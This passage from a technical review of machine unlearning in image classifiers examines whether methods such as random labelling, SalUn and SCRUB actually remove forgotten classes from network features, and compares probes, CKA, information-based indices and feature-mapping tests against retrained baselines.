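The new head misclassifies every image of A and still classifies every image of B and C correctly, so by the usual measures the model has forgotten A. But the features are unchanged, so nearest-class-centre accuracy is still 100% for all three classes, and another head could recover A immediately.

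The choice of s matters for B and C. Since μ_B and μ_C add up to −μ_A, turning w_A away from μ_A also turns it partly towards them, and the score for A on images of B and C rises from −0.61 to 0.16. With s = 1, the ascent is strong enough that these images score highest for A. Gao and colleagues' corollary proves only that forget accuracy falls to zero. The claim that a head can do this without harming the retained classes depends on their experiments, or on a gentler ascent as in this example.

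### The experiments on real networks

Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch and ran a separate forgetting experiment for each of the ten classes. Most of the unlearning methods trained for three epochs. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the full training data and measured its accuracy on test images. The table gives averages over the ten classes. Its last column comes from separate runs in which the same methods updated only the head.

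| Model | Forget accuracy at the output (%) | Probe on forgotten class (%) | Nearest centre, forgotten class (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy, head only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | – |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
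| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

UNSIR trains the network on noise designed to maximise its error on the forgotten class, then repairs the damage with retained images.

After random labelling or SalUn, the model's output never identifies the forgotten class correctly, but the probe does so 92% of the time, almost as often as in the original model. A probe on a retrained model already reaches 77%, so only the remaining 15 points or so can be information left over from training on the forgotten class.

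The pattern also appears on other datasets and when several classes are forgotten. When Gao and colleagues used random labels to remove 20 of the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet from a ResNet-50, forget accuracy fell to 1.0%, but probe accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 66.1% on the original model. Short unlearning with small steps does not seem to be the only reason the features survive. On CIFAR-100, with a learning rate thirty times the one used for CIFAR-10, probe accuracy on a single forgotten class was still 79.0% after random labelling, slightly above the original model's 75.0%.

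They also followed one run of random labelling as it forgot the aeroplane class. Forget accuracy at the output dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while probe and nearest-centre accuracy hardly moved throughout the run. Stopping before the output changed therefore can't explain why the features survived, since the run continued past that point and still did little to the class's position in feature space.

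To see what had changed instead, Gao and colleagues scaled each class's weight vector and centred class mean to length 1 and measured the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions, which the proposition predicts for the forgotten class. After unlearning, the distance had grown substantially for the forgotten class and stayed about the same for the retained ones. They call this feature-classifier misalignment and prevent it by tying the head's weights to the class means.

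The head-only runs are the most direct evidence that a model can pass the output tests without any change in its features. With the feature extractor frozen, all five unlearning methods in the table reached 0% forget accuracy on CIFAR-10, and retain accuracy was slightly higher than when they updated the whole network. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set left 47.7% forget accuracy when it updated all the weights, but 0% when it updated only the head.

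Head-only versions match full versions less closely on harder tasks. With ten CIFAR-100 classes to forget, head-only NegGrad+ reached 66.9% retain accuracy, against 70.8% for the full version, and head-only SalUn left forget accuracy at 4.2%, against 0.1% for the full version. A training-free method based on singular value decomposition failed to forget three CIFAR-10 classes in either version, with forget accuracy of 57.4% for the full network and 68.5% for the head alone.

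### Methods that change the features more

Some unlearning methods do change the features, so Gao and colleagues are too broad in describing current methods as suppressing outputs rather than erasing representations. In their results, probe accuracy fell by 27 points after NegGrad+, and nearest-centre accuracy fell from 94% to 52%. SCRUB also changed the features considerably. Jeon and colleagues likewise found SCRUB close to a retrained model on CIFAR-10. It scored −0.06 on their Information Difference Index, where 0 matches the retrained model and 1 the original, while SalUn scored 0.94.

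The loss functions may explain this, although neither group tested it. The loss changes the features only through p(x) − t, the gap between the predicted and target probabilities. Random labelling spreads its targets evenly over the nine retained classes, so once the head gives each of them a probability of one ninth on forgotten images, p(x) − t averages to zero. Individual images still produce conflicting gradients, but these cancel across the class. In gradient ascent, the gradient on the features remains large after the probability of the correct class reaches zero, because the loss it raises has no upper limit. SCRUB's distance from a confident teacher has no upper limit either. If this is right, methods whose forget loss has a finite target will tend to stop changing the features once the head has adapted, while methods without one will go on to disturb them.

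A high probe score means only that the class is still linearly separable, and the features may still have changed. When Le and colleagues used random labels to forget a CIFAR-10 class, the CKA between the unlearned and original models on the forgotten images was only 0.29. They trained on the forget set alone, with nothing to protect the other classes, so some of the difference may come from general damage. CKA also ignores the average feature vector, so on images from a single class it compares only the variation within that class. In a nearly collapsed network this variation is small, and it can be rearranged completely while the class stays just as far from its neighbours.

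### What the proof leaves open

The proposition assumes that the class means are fixed, so it describes where the head ends up if the features do not move but cannot explain why they do not. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for random labels and SalUn, since the experiments show that the forgotten class remains separable. It fits worst for NegGrad+, the practical method whose loss is closest to the one in the proof. It holds exactly in the head-only runs, where the features are frozen.

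The assumption that the original model has collapsed is also an idealisation. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the features of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 collapse for training images but not for test images. In some other networks, such as VGG on the same dataset, even the training features stayed noticeably spread out. The proof requires features to sit exactly on their class means, but Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on test images, so this requirement is not met. A looser version of the assumption does hold, because most test images lie closest to the right mean, even if they are some way from it. Nearest-centre accuracy in their original model was 94.0%, the same as the accuracy of its outputs.

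Finally, the argument applies only to class forgetting, where the forgotten images have their own weight vector in the head, which can be reversed. In sample forgetting, they share a class with retained images. If the model has fully collapsed, all images of that class have identical features, so any head gives the forgotten and retained ones the same output.

Head distillation can still do well on output tests in that setting, because much less has to change. When Jeon and colleagues removed 500 images from each CIFAR-10 class, the retrained model misclassified only 3.9% of them. A version of head distillation misclassified 3.6% and came second of eleven methods on membership inference, but its test accuracy was about 2.5 points lower than the retrained model's.

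## Measures of forgetting inside the network and what they find

A linear probe gives one accuracy for one set of labels. Other measures compare the arrangement of all the features, estimate how much information the features contain about the forget set, or test whether the unlearning can be reversed. They can give opposite results for the same method, often because their formulas measure different quantities.

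### Centred kernel alignment

CKA compares how two models arrange the same n images. The usual linear version works as follows:

1. Run the images through both models and record the features.
2. Subtract each model's average feature vector.
3. Form the two models' Gram matrices, K and L.
4. Compute

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²), with every sum running over all pairs i, j.

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is treated as a list of n² numbers. The three sums are, up to a constant, values of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), and papers usually write the formula in that notation. Rotating or uniformly scaling either model's features does not change the score. CKA requires both models' features on the same images, but no labels or training.

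A small example has four images, two of cats and two of dogs. The original model puts both cats at (1, 0) and both dogs at (−1, 0), so every entry of K is 1 or −1. An unlearned model keeps the first coordinate but changes the second from 0 to c for one cat and one dog, and to −c for the other two. The formula then gives CKA = 1/√(1 + c⁴).

| Size of the new coordinate, c | CKA with the original model | Cats and dogs separable? |
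|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | Perfectly |
| 1 | 0.71 | Perfectly |
| 3 | 0.11 | Perfectly |

The first coordinate is the same in all three rows, so the model has lost no information about cats and dogs even when the CKA is 0.11. The score is low because the new variation is much larger than the old. The top row has the opposite problem, because its second coordinate splits the images into two groups as cleanly as the first does but hardly affects the score. If those two groups were forgotten and unseen images, a CKA of 0.99995 would hide the difference that matters for unlearning. A direction's influence on CKA grows with its variance, and information about the forget set may lie in directions with very little variance.

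### A hundred ImageNet classes

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) reports the largest set of CKA comparisons, using ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Kim, Cha and Kim used existing unlearning methods to remove 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50, then computed each unlearned model's CKA with the original model and with a retrained one. Every method left the features closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's, the opposite of what successful unlearning should do.

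Some of that closeness would remain even if a method had removed everything the forget set contributed, because the unlearned model starts from the original's weights and the retrained model starts from new random ones. That difference alone lowers the CKA between them. The result does show that the features moved little toward the retrained model's, but not how much of what remains concerns the 100 classes. An audit against many retrained models is better suited to measuring that.

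Kim and colleagues suspected that the methods take a shortcut by mainly changing the last layer. They ran each method twice, once with every layer trainable and once with only the last, and found high CKA between the two versions' features. Training only the last layer leaves the original model's features unchanged, so this result is another comparison with the original model. The new evidence comes from comparing outputs. Kim and colleagues score output agreement by multiplying four terms, each equal to 1 minus the gap in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models. The four gaps cover forget and retain classes, on training and test images, so a gap of five percentage points on all four gives 0.95⁴ = 0.81. Restricting a method to the last layer changed this score relatively little.

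Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn produced models with very low CKA with both the original and the retrained model. These methods would have ranked best if forgetting were measured by low similarity to the original. Kim and colleagues also plotted the features with t-SNE, which places points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together. In the original and retrained models, each class formed its own cluster, including the 100 classes excluded from the retrained model's training data. In the models produced by the three methods, the forgotten classes were scattered across the whole plot.

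On CIFAR-10, Jeon and colleagues saw almost the reverse. Their retrained model scattered the forgotten class among the other nine, while random labels and SalUn kept it in a tight cluster, as in the original model. This is probably because training on 900 classes, unlike training on nine, gives a network features general enough to group images of an unfamiliar class. Scattered features can therefore indicate forgetting on a small dataset but damage on a large one. The set-up also matters, because Kim and colleagues ran these three methods on the forget set alone, without SalUn's usual retain-set term.

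To separate damage from forgetting, Kim and colleagues also measure how useful the features remain for other tasks. They take images from three other collections (household objects, bird species and a set of 126 everyday classes in several drawing styles), classify each test image by a vote among its five nearest neighbours in feature space, and compare the accuracy with the retrained model's. Their combined score is

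(1 − gap in nearest-neighbour accuracy) × (CKA with the retrained model).

A badly damaged model has a large gap, so it scores low. But the product doesn't show which factor lowered the score. For example, a CKA of 0.60 with no gap and a CKA of 0.75 with a 20-point gap both give 0.60.

They also changed which classes to forget. When the classes are chosen at random, many similar ones remain. A network retrained without one species of bird can still learn from other birds, so it may develop much the same features as the original, leaving little difference for the test to detect. In their harder version, the forget set consists of the ImageNet classes most similar to the collection used for the comparison, such as the 100 closest to the bird images. The retrained model should then differ more from the original, and a method that kept the old features should be easier to detect.

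Other researchers have made low CKA with the original model a goal in itself. In their CIFAR-10 benchmark, Le and colleagues treat a lower value as better on forget images and a higher value as better on retain images. Yet a retrained model's CKA with the original is well above zero. In *OPC*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) removed three CIFAR-10 classes from a ResNet-18, and the retrained model's CKA with the original was 0.54 on forget images. Their own method, One-Point Contraction, reached 0.10, so its features were much less similar to the original's than the retrained model's were.

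### Alignment within one model

Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, avoid comparing two feature spaces. They start from the observation that a network describes unfamiliar images with whatever features it has learned for familiar ones. Let F be the matrix whose columns are the features of the forget images, and let P be the projection onto the main directions of variation among the retain images. The measure is

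dimensional alignment = ‖FFᵀP‖ / ‖FFᵀ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the forget features lie entirely within the retain set's main directions and 0 if they are perpendicular to them.

On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.34 for original models and 0.79 for retrained ones. Training on a class gives that class its own directions, while a model that never trained on it places it among the other classes. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100 (0.50 against 0.74) and Tiny-ImageNet (0.59 against 0.73).

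The calculation needs only one model, but the score is hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison. A score of 0.75 would match retraining on CIFAR-100 but fall short when the forget set is one subclass of a broader CIFAR class, where retrained models averaged 0.84. The measure can also miss a forgotten class that lies far from the retained images along a direction they share. If the retained images lie between −1 and 1 on some axis and the forgotten ones all lie at 5, the two sets align perfectly, but a simple threshold still separates them.

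### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues measure information instead of geometry. Let Y be 1 if an image belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, and let Z_ℓ be the features at layer ℓ. The mutual information I(Z_ℓ; Y) is how much seeing the features reduces uncertainty about Y. If a tenth of the images belong to the forget set, the mutual information cannot exceed 0.47 bits, which is the uncertainty about Y before seeing the features.

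Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a deep network, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it separately at each layer:

1. Freeze the model up to layer ℓ.
2. Attach the remaining layers with new random weights, followed by a linear projection. Together they turn the features z into a vector f(z).
3. Give each of the two labels its own trainable vector, g(0) and g(1).
4. On batches of K images, train f and g to maximise the average over k of

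log [ exp(f(zₖ)·g(yₖ)) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp(f(zₖ)·g(yⱼ))) ].

The average, known as the InfoNCE objective, is high when each image's vector fits its own label better than it fits the labels of the batch as a whole. Its expected value is a lower bound on the mutual information. For ResNets and vision transformers, only one measurement is taken per block of layers, to save time.

At the last layer of the feature extractor, only the projection is left to attach, so the estimate depends on a linear classifier that separates forget images from retain images, much as a probe would. At earlier layers, the attached part is itself a network and can find nonlinear patterns, so the index is broader than a probe on the final features. The estimates therefore reflect how easily a network of a certain size can extract Y, which is not quite the same as how much information about Y the layer contains. An early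 layer that preserves most of the image also preserves the class, even in a model that never trained on that class.

The index compares the estimates for the unlearned model (u), the original (o) and a retrained model (r), summed over the layers:

IDI = Σ [I(Z_ℓᵘ; Y) − I(Z_ℓʳ; Y)] / Σ [I(Z_ℓᵒ; Y) − I(Z_ℓʳ; Y)].

A value of 0 matches the retrained model, and 1 matches the original model. A negative value means the forget set is harder to pick out than in the retrained model, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning.

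Suppose a network has three blocks, with estimates of 0.46, 0.45 and 0.44 bits in the original model and 0.46, 0.40 and 0.29 in the retrained one. The denominator is the difference between their totals, 1.35 − 1.15 = 0.20. An unlearned model with 0.46, 0.44 and 0.40 totals 1.30, so its index is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. But one with 0.46, 0.45 and 0.24 has the same total as the retrained model and scores 0, even though its second block still matches the original. Excess at one layer can cancel a deficit at another, so the curve over the layers is worth checking as well as the index.

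Jeon and colleagues applied the index to the removal of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and of five ImageNet-1K classes from a ResNet-50. Two families of methods in their comparison change only the last k layers, using the retain set. EU-k retrains these layers from scratch, and CF-k continues training them. The membership columns give the attack's success rate on forget images, which should be close to its success rate against the retrained model.

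| Method | CIFAR-10: membership (%) | CIFAR-10: index | ImageNet-1K: membership (%) | ImageNet-1K: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 10.6 | 0 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.671 | 8.2 | 0.102 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 0.830 | 0.2 | 1.002 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.4 | 0.334 | 4.2 | 0.328 |
| Incompetent teacher | 68.2 | 1.014 | 69.1 | 1.152 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 0.936 | 0.5 | 0.343 |
| SCRUB | 19.7 | −0.056 | 7.4 | 0.517 |
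| ℓ1-sparse | 1.6 | 0.293 | 8.8 | 0.239 |
| EU-5 | 0.1 | 0.528 | 13.3 | 0.183 |
| CF-5 | 0.0 | 0.675 | 10.2 | 0.701 |
| EU-10 | 15.2 | −0.349 | 16.7 | −0.051 |
| CF-10 | 11.6 | −0.060 | 14.0 | 0.608 |

CF-5 on ImageNet is the clearest case of a model passing output tests without matching the retrained model's features. Its membership score was within a point of the retrained model's and it misclassified every forgotten image, but its index was 0.701. Unlearning took 82 minutes, compared with 44 hours for retraining.

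Comparing CF-5 with EU-5 helps to locate the problem. Both methods leave everything below the last five layers unchanged from the original, so those layers contribute the same amount to both scores. The difference between 0.701 and 0.183 must come from the last five layers. CF-5 starts them from weights that already separate the forgotten classes, and training on the retain set does little to change that. EU-5 starts them from random weights, which lowers its test accuracy to 71.2%, compared with 75.9% for the retrained model.

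EU-10 on ImageNet has an index of −0.051, which looks nearly ideal, but its test accuracy was only 65.8%. The ten freshly trained layers had lost much of what the network had learned about every class, including the forgotten ones. An index near zero is good evidence of forgetting only if the network also stays accurate on the retained classes.

Scores also change from one dataset to the other. SCRUB rose from slight over-unlearning on CIFAR-10 to 0.517 on ImageNet, while SalUn fell from 0.936 to 0.343. CF-10 rose from −0.060 to 0.608, probably because ten layers are more than half of a ResNet-18 but only a fifth of a ResNet-50. Each score describes a method with particular settings on a particular network, and a ranking on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to the ranking on ImageNet.

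The incompetent teacher scored above 1 on both datasets, so its forget images were easier to pick out than in the original model. The index doesn't distinguish between information left over from the original training and new traces created by unlearning. Imitating a random network may well make the forget images recognisable in a new way.

The index is fairly stable. Over five CIFAR-10 runs, its standard deviation was at most 0.027 for every method, while the incompetent teacher's membership score varied by 43 points around its mean of 68. But computing the index requires the weights of all three models, examples of both forget and retain images, and a separate training run for each block of each model. Where no retrained model exists, Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference. Methods can still be ranked against one another this way, but a score of 0 then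 means only that a method is as good as the reference.

### Mapping the features back

Jung and colleagues test whether a single linear map can undo the unlearning. With h_o for the original model's features and h_u for the unlearned model's, they solve

W* = the matrix W that minimises Σ |h_o(x) − W h_u(x)|²

over a small validation set. They then apply W* to the unlearned features, pass the result to the original model's head and measure accuracy on the forget set. Solving for the matrix takes about six seconds and involves no gradient training.

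Feature mapping is a linear probe that learns from the original model's scores instead of from labels. It needs the original model's features and head, as well as images of the forgotten classes. It uses a matrix W* to fit the original model's 512 features from the unlearned ones, then applies the original head. Because the head is also linear, the two steps are equivalent to applying one combined matrix to the unlearned features. With least squares, fitting the original model's ten scores directly gives the same matrix, apart from the offsets. Feature mapping has the usual limits of a linear probe, and it also misses anything the original head ignored.

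Feature mapping is an odd attack because it requires the original model, and anyone who has that model can already recognise the forgotten classes. It is a reasonable audit for the organisation that did the unlearning. Jung and colleagues also ran a version without the original model, which fits a new head to the true labels by least squares. The results were almost the same. After SCRUB, for example, feature mapping recovered 89.4% accuracy on the forget set and the new head recovered 89.0%.

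One study compared twelve existing methods for removing three CIFAR-10 classes. Before the feature mapping attack, nearly all the unlearned models had a forget accuracy close to zero. For the eleven methods with detailed results, the attack restored it to between 86.6% (gradient ascent) and 99.4% (boundary expanding, which assigns forget images to an extra dummy class). The original model scored 99.4%.

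The retrained model also recovered to 70.3% without ever having seen those classes, so only the part above 70% can be residual information. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the retrained model reached 88.4%, only 11 points below the original. A measure from *ESC* (2025) does not correct for this. Its "knowledge retention rate" divides a probe's accuracy on the forgotten training images by the original model's accuracy. With Jung and colleagues' figures for a newly fitted head, a retrained model would have a retention rate of 72%, even though it had never seen the forgotten classes.

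Comparing training images with test images of the forgotten classes gives more specific evidence of what the models retain. Feature mapping recovered 70.3% on training images and 70.4% on test images for the retrained model, which had trained on neither. The figures were 96.1% and 91.3% for SalUn, and 89.4% and 84.6% for SCRUB. Both gaps are about five points, as large as the original model's (99.4% against 94.8%). The unlearned models therefore appear to retain information about the particular images in the forget set, beyond a general ability to recognise the class. Jung and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and membership tests on features would examine it more directly.

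When a random tenth of the training images was removed instead of whole classes, the attack recovered almost no accuracy. SCRUB's forget accuracy was 99.2% before the attack and 99.4% after it, and the retrained model's went from 90.8% to 90.5%. Accuracy was already high before the attack, so a measure based on restoring accuracy reveals little about sample forgetting.

Another of their experiments reconstructs forgotten images from gradients. They give the attacker the true gradient of the loss on a forget image, and the attacker searches for an input that produces the same gradient. The attack recovered recognisable pictures from almost every unlearned model and also from the retrained model. The retrained model had never trained on those images, so the pictures must come from the gradient the attacker was given. The experiment shows what a leaked gradient can reveal, but it is not evidence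 that unlearning left anything in the network.

### Where the measures disagree

The table below compares the measures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The index comes from Jeon and colleagues, who removed one class, and the other columns come from Jung and colleagues, who removed three. The last column puts the recovered accuracies on the index's scale, with the retrained model's 70.3% as 0 and the original's 99.4% as 1.

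| Model | Index | CKA with original, forget images | Recovered forget accuracy (%) | Recovered, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1.00 | 99.4 | 1 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.54 | 70.3 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 0.63 | 86.6 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.65 | 90.6 | 0.70 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 0.77 | 94.4 | 0.83 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.65 | 96.1 | 0.88 |
| Incompetent teacher | 1.014 | 0.70 | 99.3 | 1.00 |
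| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.78 | 89.4 | 0.66 |

The index and the recovery test rank the five methods other than SCRUB in the same order, and for four of them the two scores differ by about 0.05 or less. Some of that closeness may be luck, since the forget sets and training runs were different. But both measures depend on how easily something can be read out of the features, so they should agree more often than not.

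CKA does not track either of them. SalUn and fine-tuning are equally similar to the original by CKA, but the forgotten classes are easier to recover after SalUn. On forget images, the incompetent teacher's class scores have a CKA of only 0.04 with the original's, but its features have a CKA of 0.70, and the linear map recovers essentially everything.

On SVHN, low similarity to the original model's features is a misleading sign of forgetting. After random labelling, the features of forget images had a CKA of 0.26 with the original's, lower than the retrained model's 0.39, so by this measure random labelling forgot more than retraining. Yet feature mapping recovered 92.2% accuracy after random labelling, against 88.4% for the retrained model. The incompetent teacher had an even lower CKA, 0.18, and a higher recovered accuracy, 94.8%. The same thing happens with the cats and dogs in the small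 example, where a large new source of variation lowers the similarity score but leaves the old distinction intact.

SCRUB is the hardest method to judge. It scores level with retraining on the index for CIFAR-10, but in Jung and colleagues' results it is among the methods closest to the original model in CKA and keeps about two thirds of the recoverable excess. Differences in training probably explain much of this. Jung and colleagues ran SCRUB for only three epochs, with a learning rate one sixtieth of the one they used for random labels, and so little training can reverse the outputs without changing the features much. Consistent with the index, probes by Gao and colleagues and by Yong and colleagues found the forgotten class about as easy to separate after SCRUB as after retraining.

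Yong and colleagues also found SCRUB's features well outside the normal range of CKA between retrained models, which is compatible with its clean index on CIFAR-10. SCRUB's unlimited forget loss can rearrange the features into a pattern that retraining would never produce. CKA detects this rearrangement, while the index and the probe measure only whether the forgotten class has become easier to pick out. It had become easier to pick out on ImageNet, where SCRUB's index was 0.517, but not on CIFAR-10.

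## The retrained model as the standard of comparison

A probe or a similar test can support two different claims about an unlearned model. The first is that somebody who has the features and some labelled images can recover the forgotten content. The second is that the features hold residual information, meaning that the same test recovers more from them than from a retrained model's features. A recovery rate of 90% is enough to establish the first claim, but it is little evidence for the second without a retrained model's score on the same test, which can be surprisingly high.

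### Recovering a class that was absent from training

Gao and colleagues ran their linear probe on ResNets that they had retrained from scratch without the forgotten classes.

| Forgotten classes | Probe on the original model (%) | Probe on the retrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 94.0 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.0 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.9 | 60.9 |
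| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 of 200 | 60.8 | 46.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.1 | 30.4 |

Gao and colleagues attribute these scores to transferable features. A network that learns to tell horses, deer and dogs apart needs features that respond to fur, legs and outlines. Pictures of cats also activate those features, but in a different combination, and a probe can pick out cats if that combination is separable from the others in 512 dimensions. The same property lets people reuse trained networks for new tasks.

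The CIFAR-100 rows fit that account. The dataset's classes are divided into 20 groups of five related classes. Removing a single class leaves the other four in its group in the training data, while each ten-class set consists of two whole groups. The retrained model's score drops from 85% to 61% when the related classes are also removed, while the original model's score hardly changes. Part of the drop may occur because the probe must now also tell ten unfamiliar classes from one another.

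Surprisingly, a probe finds a single forgotten CIFAR-100 class more easily in networks that never trained on it than in the original networks. The ten-point lead is uncertain because it comes from five classes with 100 test images each, and the standard deviations are 5.9 points for the retrained models and 11.6 for the originals. But there is also a reason to expect such a lead. Accuracy on the forgotten class measures how many of its images the probe identifies and ignores images from other classes that the probe wrongly assigns to it. A retrained network has fitted its retained training images, so they probably lie in tight clusters, while the forgotten class's images are new to it and spread out. A probe trained on both may assign most of the space outside the clusters to the forgotten class. Consistent with this explanation, the probe's accuracy on the retained classes was 1.9 points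 below that of the retrained model's own output on CIFAR-100 and 4.3 points below it on CIFAR-10. In the original models, the probe and output accuracies agreed to within 0.1 points.

The meaning of an unlearned model's probe score depends on the baseline. After random labelling, the probe reached 79.0% on a single CIFAR-100 class. That is above the original model's score but six points below the retrained model's, so there is no sign of residual information on this test. On 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, the probe reached 57.8% after random labelling, 27 points above the retrained model's score.

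### How the probe's training changes the verdict

Three groups trained a new linear head on the features of a ResNet-18 that had been retrained without one CIFAR-10 class. Their scores for the missing class range from about 40% to 77%.

| Study | Training of the new head | Retrained model (%) | An unlearned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | A random 2% of the images | At most 41 | Over 82 (SalUn) |
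| Yong and colleagues | All images, 10 epochs | 45.1 | 70.2 (SSD) |
| Gao and colleagues | All images | 77.4 | 92.6 (SalUn) |

SSD, or selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the other data.

Two per cent of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images, about 100 of them from the forgotten class, while the full training set has 5,000 images of that class. A new head trained on the small sample can identify a class that is far from the others, as the forgotten class is in the original model. Training on all 5,000 examples also lets the head combine many weak differences, which helps the retrained model most. SalUn's excess over retraining is therefore more than 41 points with the small sample but 15 with all the data.

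The length of training probably also matters. Yong and colleagues used every image but trained for only ten epochs with a small learning rate. Their networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which should make the features more transferable, yet the probe on the retrained model reached only 45%.

Using a baseline from another paper can therefore reverse the conclusion. SSD's 70.2% is 25 points above the retrained model that Yong and colleagues tested with the same probe, which is the fair comparison, but 7 points below the one that Gao and colleagues tested with their own probe.

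The right budget depends on the claim. A large budget is better for testing whether the features contain the information at all. A small one is more relevant to most practical concerns, because somebody who already has 5,000 labelled pictures of a class can train a decent classifier without the unlearned model. Scores at several budgets would be more informative than a score at any single one.

### Retraining from a pretrained checkpoint

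The retrained models discussed so far mostly started from random weights. Many real classifiers start from a network pretrained on a large collection, and retraining them often means fine-tuning the pretrained network again without the forget set. Gao and colleagues did this with ViT-S/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. A probe identified the missing CIFAR-10 class with 97.7% accuracy in the retrained model and 98.2% in the original, so fine-tuning on images of that class had added almost nothing that the probe could measure.

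Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different test in *Suppression or Deletion*. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a larger transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then used twelve methods, including retraining from the pretrained checkpoint, to remove the bird class from the CIFAR-10 model and the petrol pump class from the ImageNette model.

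The test relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and can turn the list back into a vector. Single entries of the list often correspond to something recognisable. At each of three intermediate layers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Encode the layer's activations, keeping 16 active entries for CIFAR-10 and 32 for ImageNette.
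2. Drop the entries that are always or never active. Rank the others by F1 score, which is high if an entry is active on most images of the forgotten class and on few others, and keep the best 20 or 40.
3. Run a forget image through both the original and the unlearned model. If a chosen entry has the value o in the original and u in the unlearned model, change it in the unlearned model to u + 10(o − u).
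4. Decode the list and pass the result through the unlearned model's remaining layers.

To check step 2, Jang and colleagues removed the chosen entries. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell by 83 to 99 points, while accuracy on the other classes changed by about half a point at most. If the forgotten class returns after step 4, they take this as evidence that unlearning had only suppressed it. The table gives the accuracy on the forgotten class after steering at layers 8, 9 and 10.

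| Method | CIFAR-10, birds (%) | ImageNette, petrol pumps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained from the checkpoint | 95.7, 99.6, 99.4 | 43.4, 84.8, 99.0 |
| Random labels | 100, 100, 100 | 4.3, 82.8, 99.8 |
| SalUn | 63.3, 72.8, 96.3 | 33.2, 97.1, 100 |
| Incompetent teacher | 0.5, 0.6, 0.0 | 2.9, 7.4, 1.2 |
| EU-K | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class, and that even retraining does not remove what the network learned in pretraining. The test is a poor measure of residual information because a method can score 99% on it and still do no worse than the retrained model.

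The percentages also make the evidence for recoverability look stronger than it is. Step 3 takes its values from the original model, which still recognises birds, and multiplies their difference from the unlearned model's values by ten. An entry that is 1 in the original and 0.2 in the unlearned model becomes 8.2. High restoration therefore shows that the later layers respond to the bird entries when these are supplied, but not whether the unlearned model can produce them itself. The retrained model's head was trained without any images labelled "bird", yet it classified nearly all the steered images as birds. This may be because training on nine classes lowers the bird score for anything that resembles those classes, so "bird" scores highest for an extreme activation that resembles none of them. Steering the same number of randomly chosen entries would test this.

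Low restoration is not good evidence of deletion either. EU-K retrains the last layers from random weights, and nothing makes those layers use the original model's coordinates, so they may be unable to use the values that step 3 copies in. On a ResNet-18, Jeon and colleagues' information index was 0.528 after EU-5, about halfway between retraining and the original. The incompetent teacher scored 1.014 on the same network, although Jang and colleagues class it among the methods that come closer to deletion. The architectures differ, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Jang and colleagues also caution that sparse autoencoders can extract features even from randomly initialised networks.

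In the ImageNette experiment, calling the reference model "retrained" is doubtful, because it was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet's classes, and so had almost certainly trained on petrol pumps before fine-tuning began. Yong and colleagues suggest choosing the reference model according to the deletion request. If the data to delete were only in the fine-tuning set, the right reference is a model fine-tuned from the same checkpoint without them, and anything it learned about petrol pumps in pretraining is legitimate. This reference doesn't help if the data were in the pretraining set.

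### An audit against ten retrained models

To allow for variation between retrained models, Yong and colleagues compare each unlearned model with their ten retrained ResNet-18s on six diagnostics. Two are CKA scores, one for forget images and one for retain images. Two more, again one for each set of images, measure the cosine of the angle between the shift in the average feature vector from the original model to the unlearned model and the shift from the original model to a retrained one. For the last two, they split each forget image's features into a part along the direction of the retraining shift and a part perpendicular to it, and compute CKA for each part.

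For each diagnostic, the ten models are resampled 10,000 times, and all the pairs in each resample are used to form a reference interval. The outside rate is the share of resamples in which the tested model falls outside the interval. A rate of at most 5% counts as "no signature", a rate of at least 95% counts as "detected", and anything in between is inconclusive. To check for false alarms, the audit is also run on a held-out retrained model as if it were an unlearned one.

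| Diagnostic | Range for retrained models | Outside rate, held-out retrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
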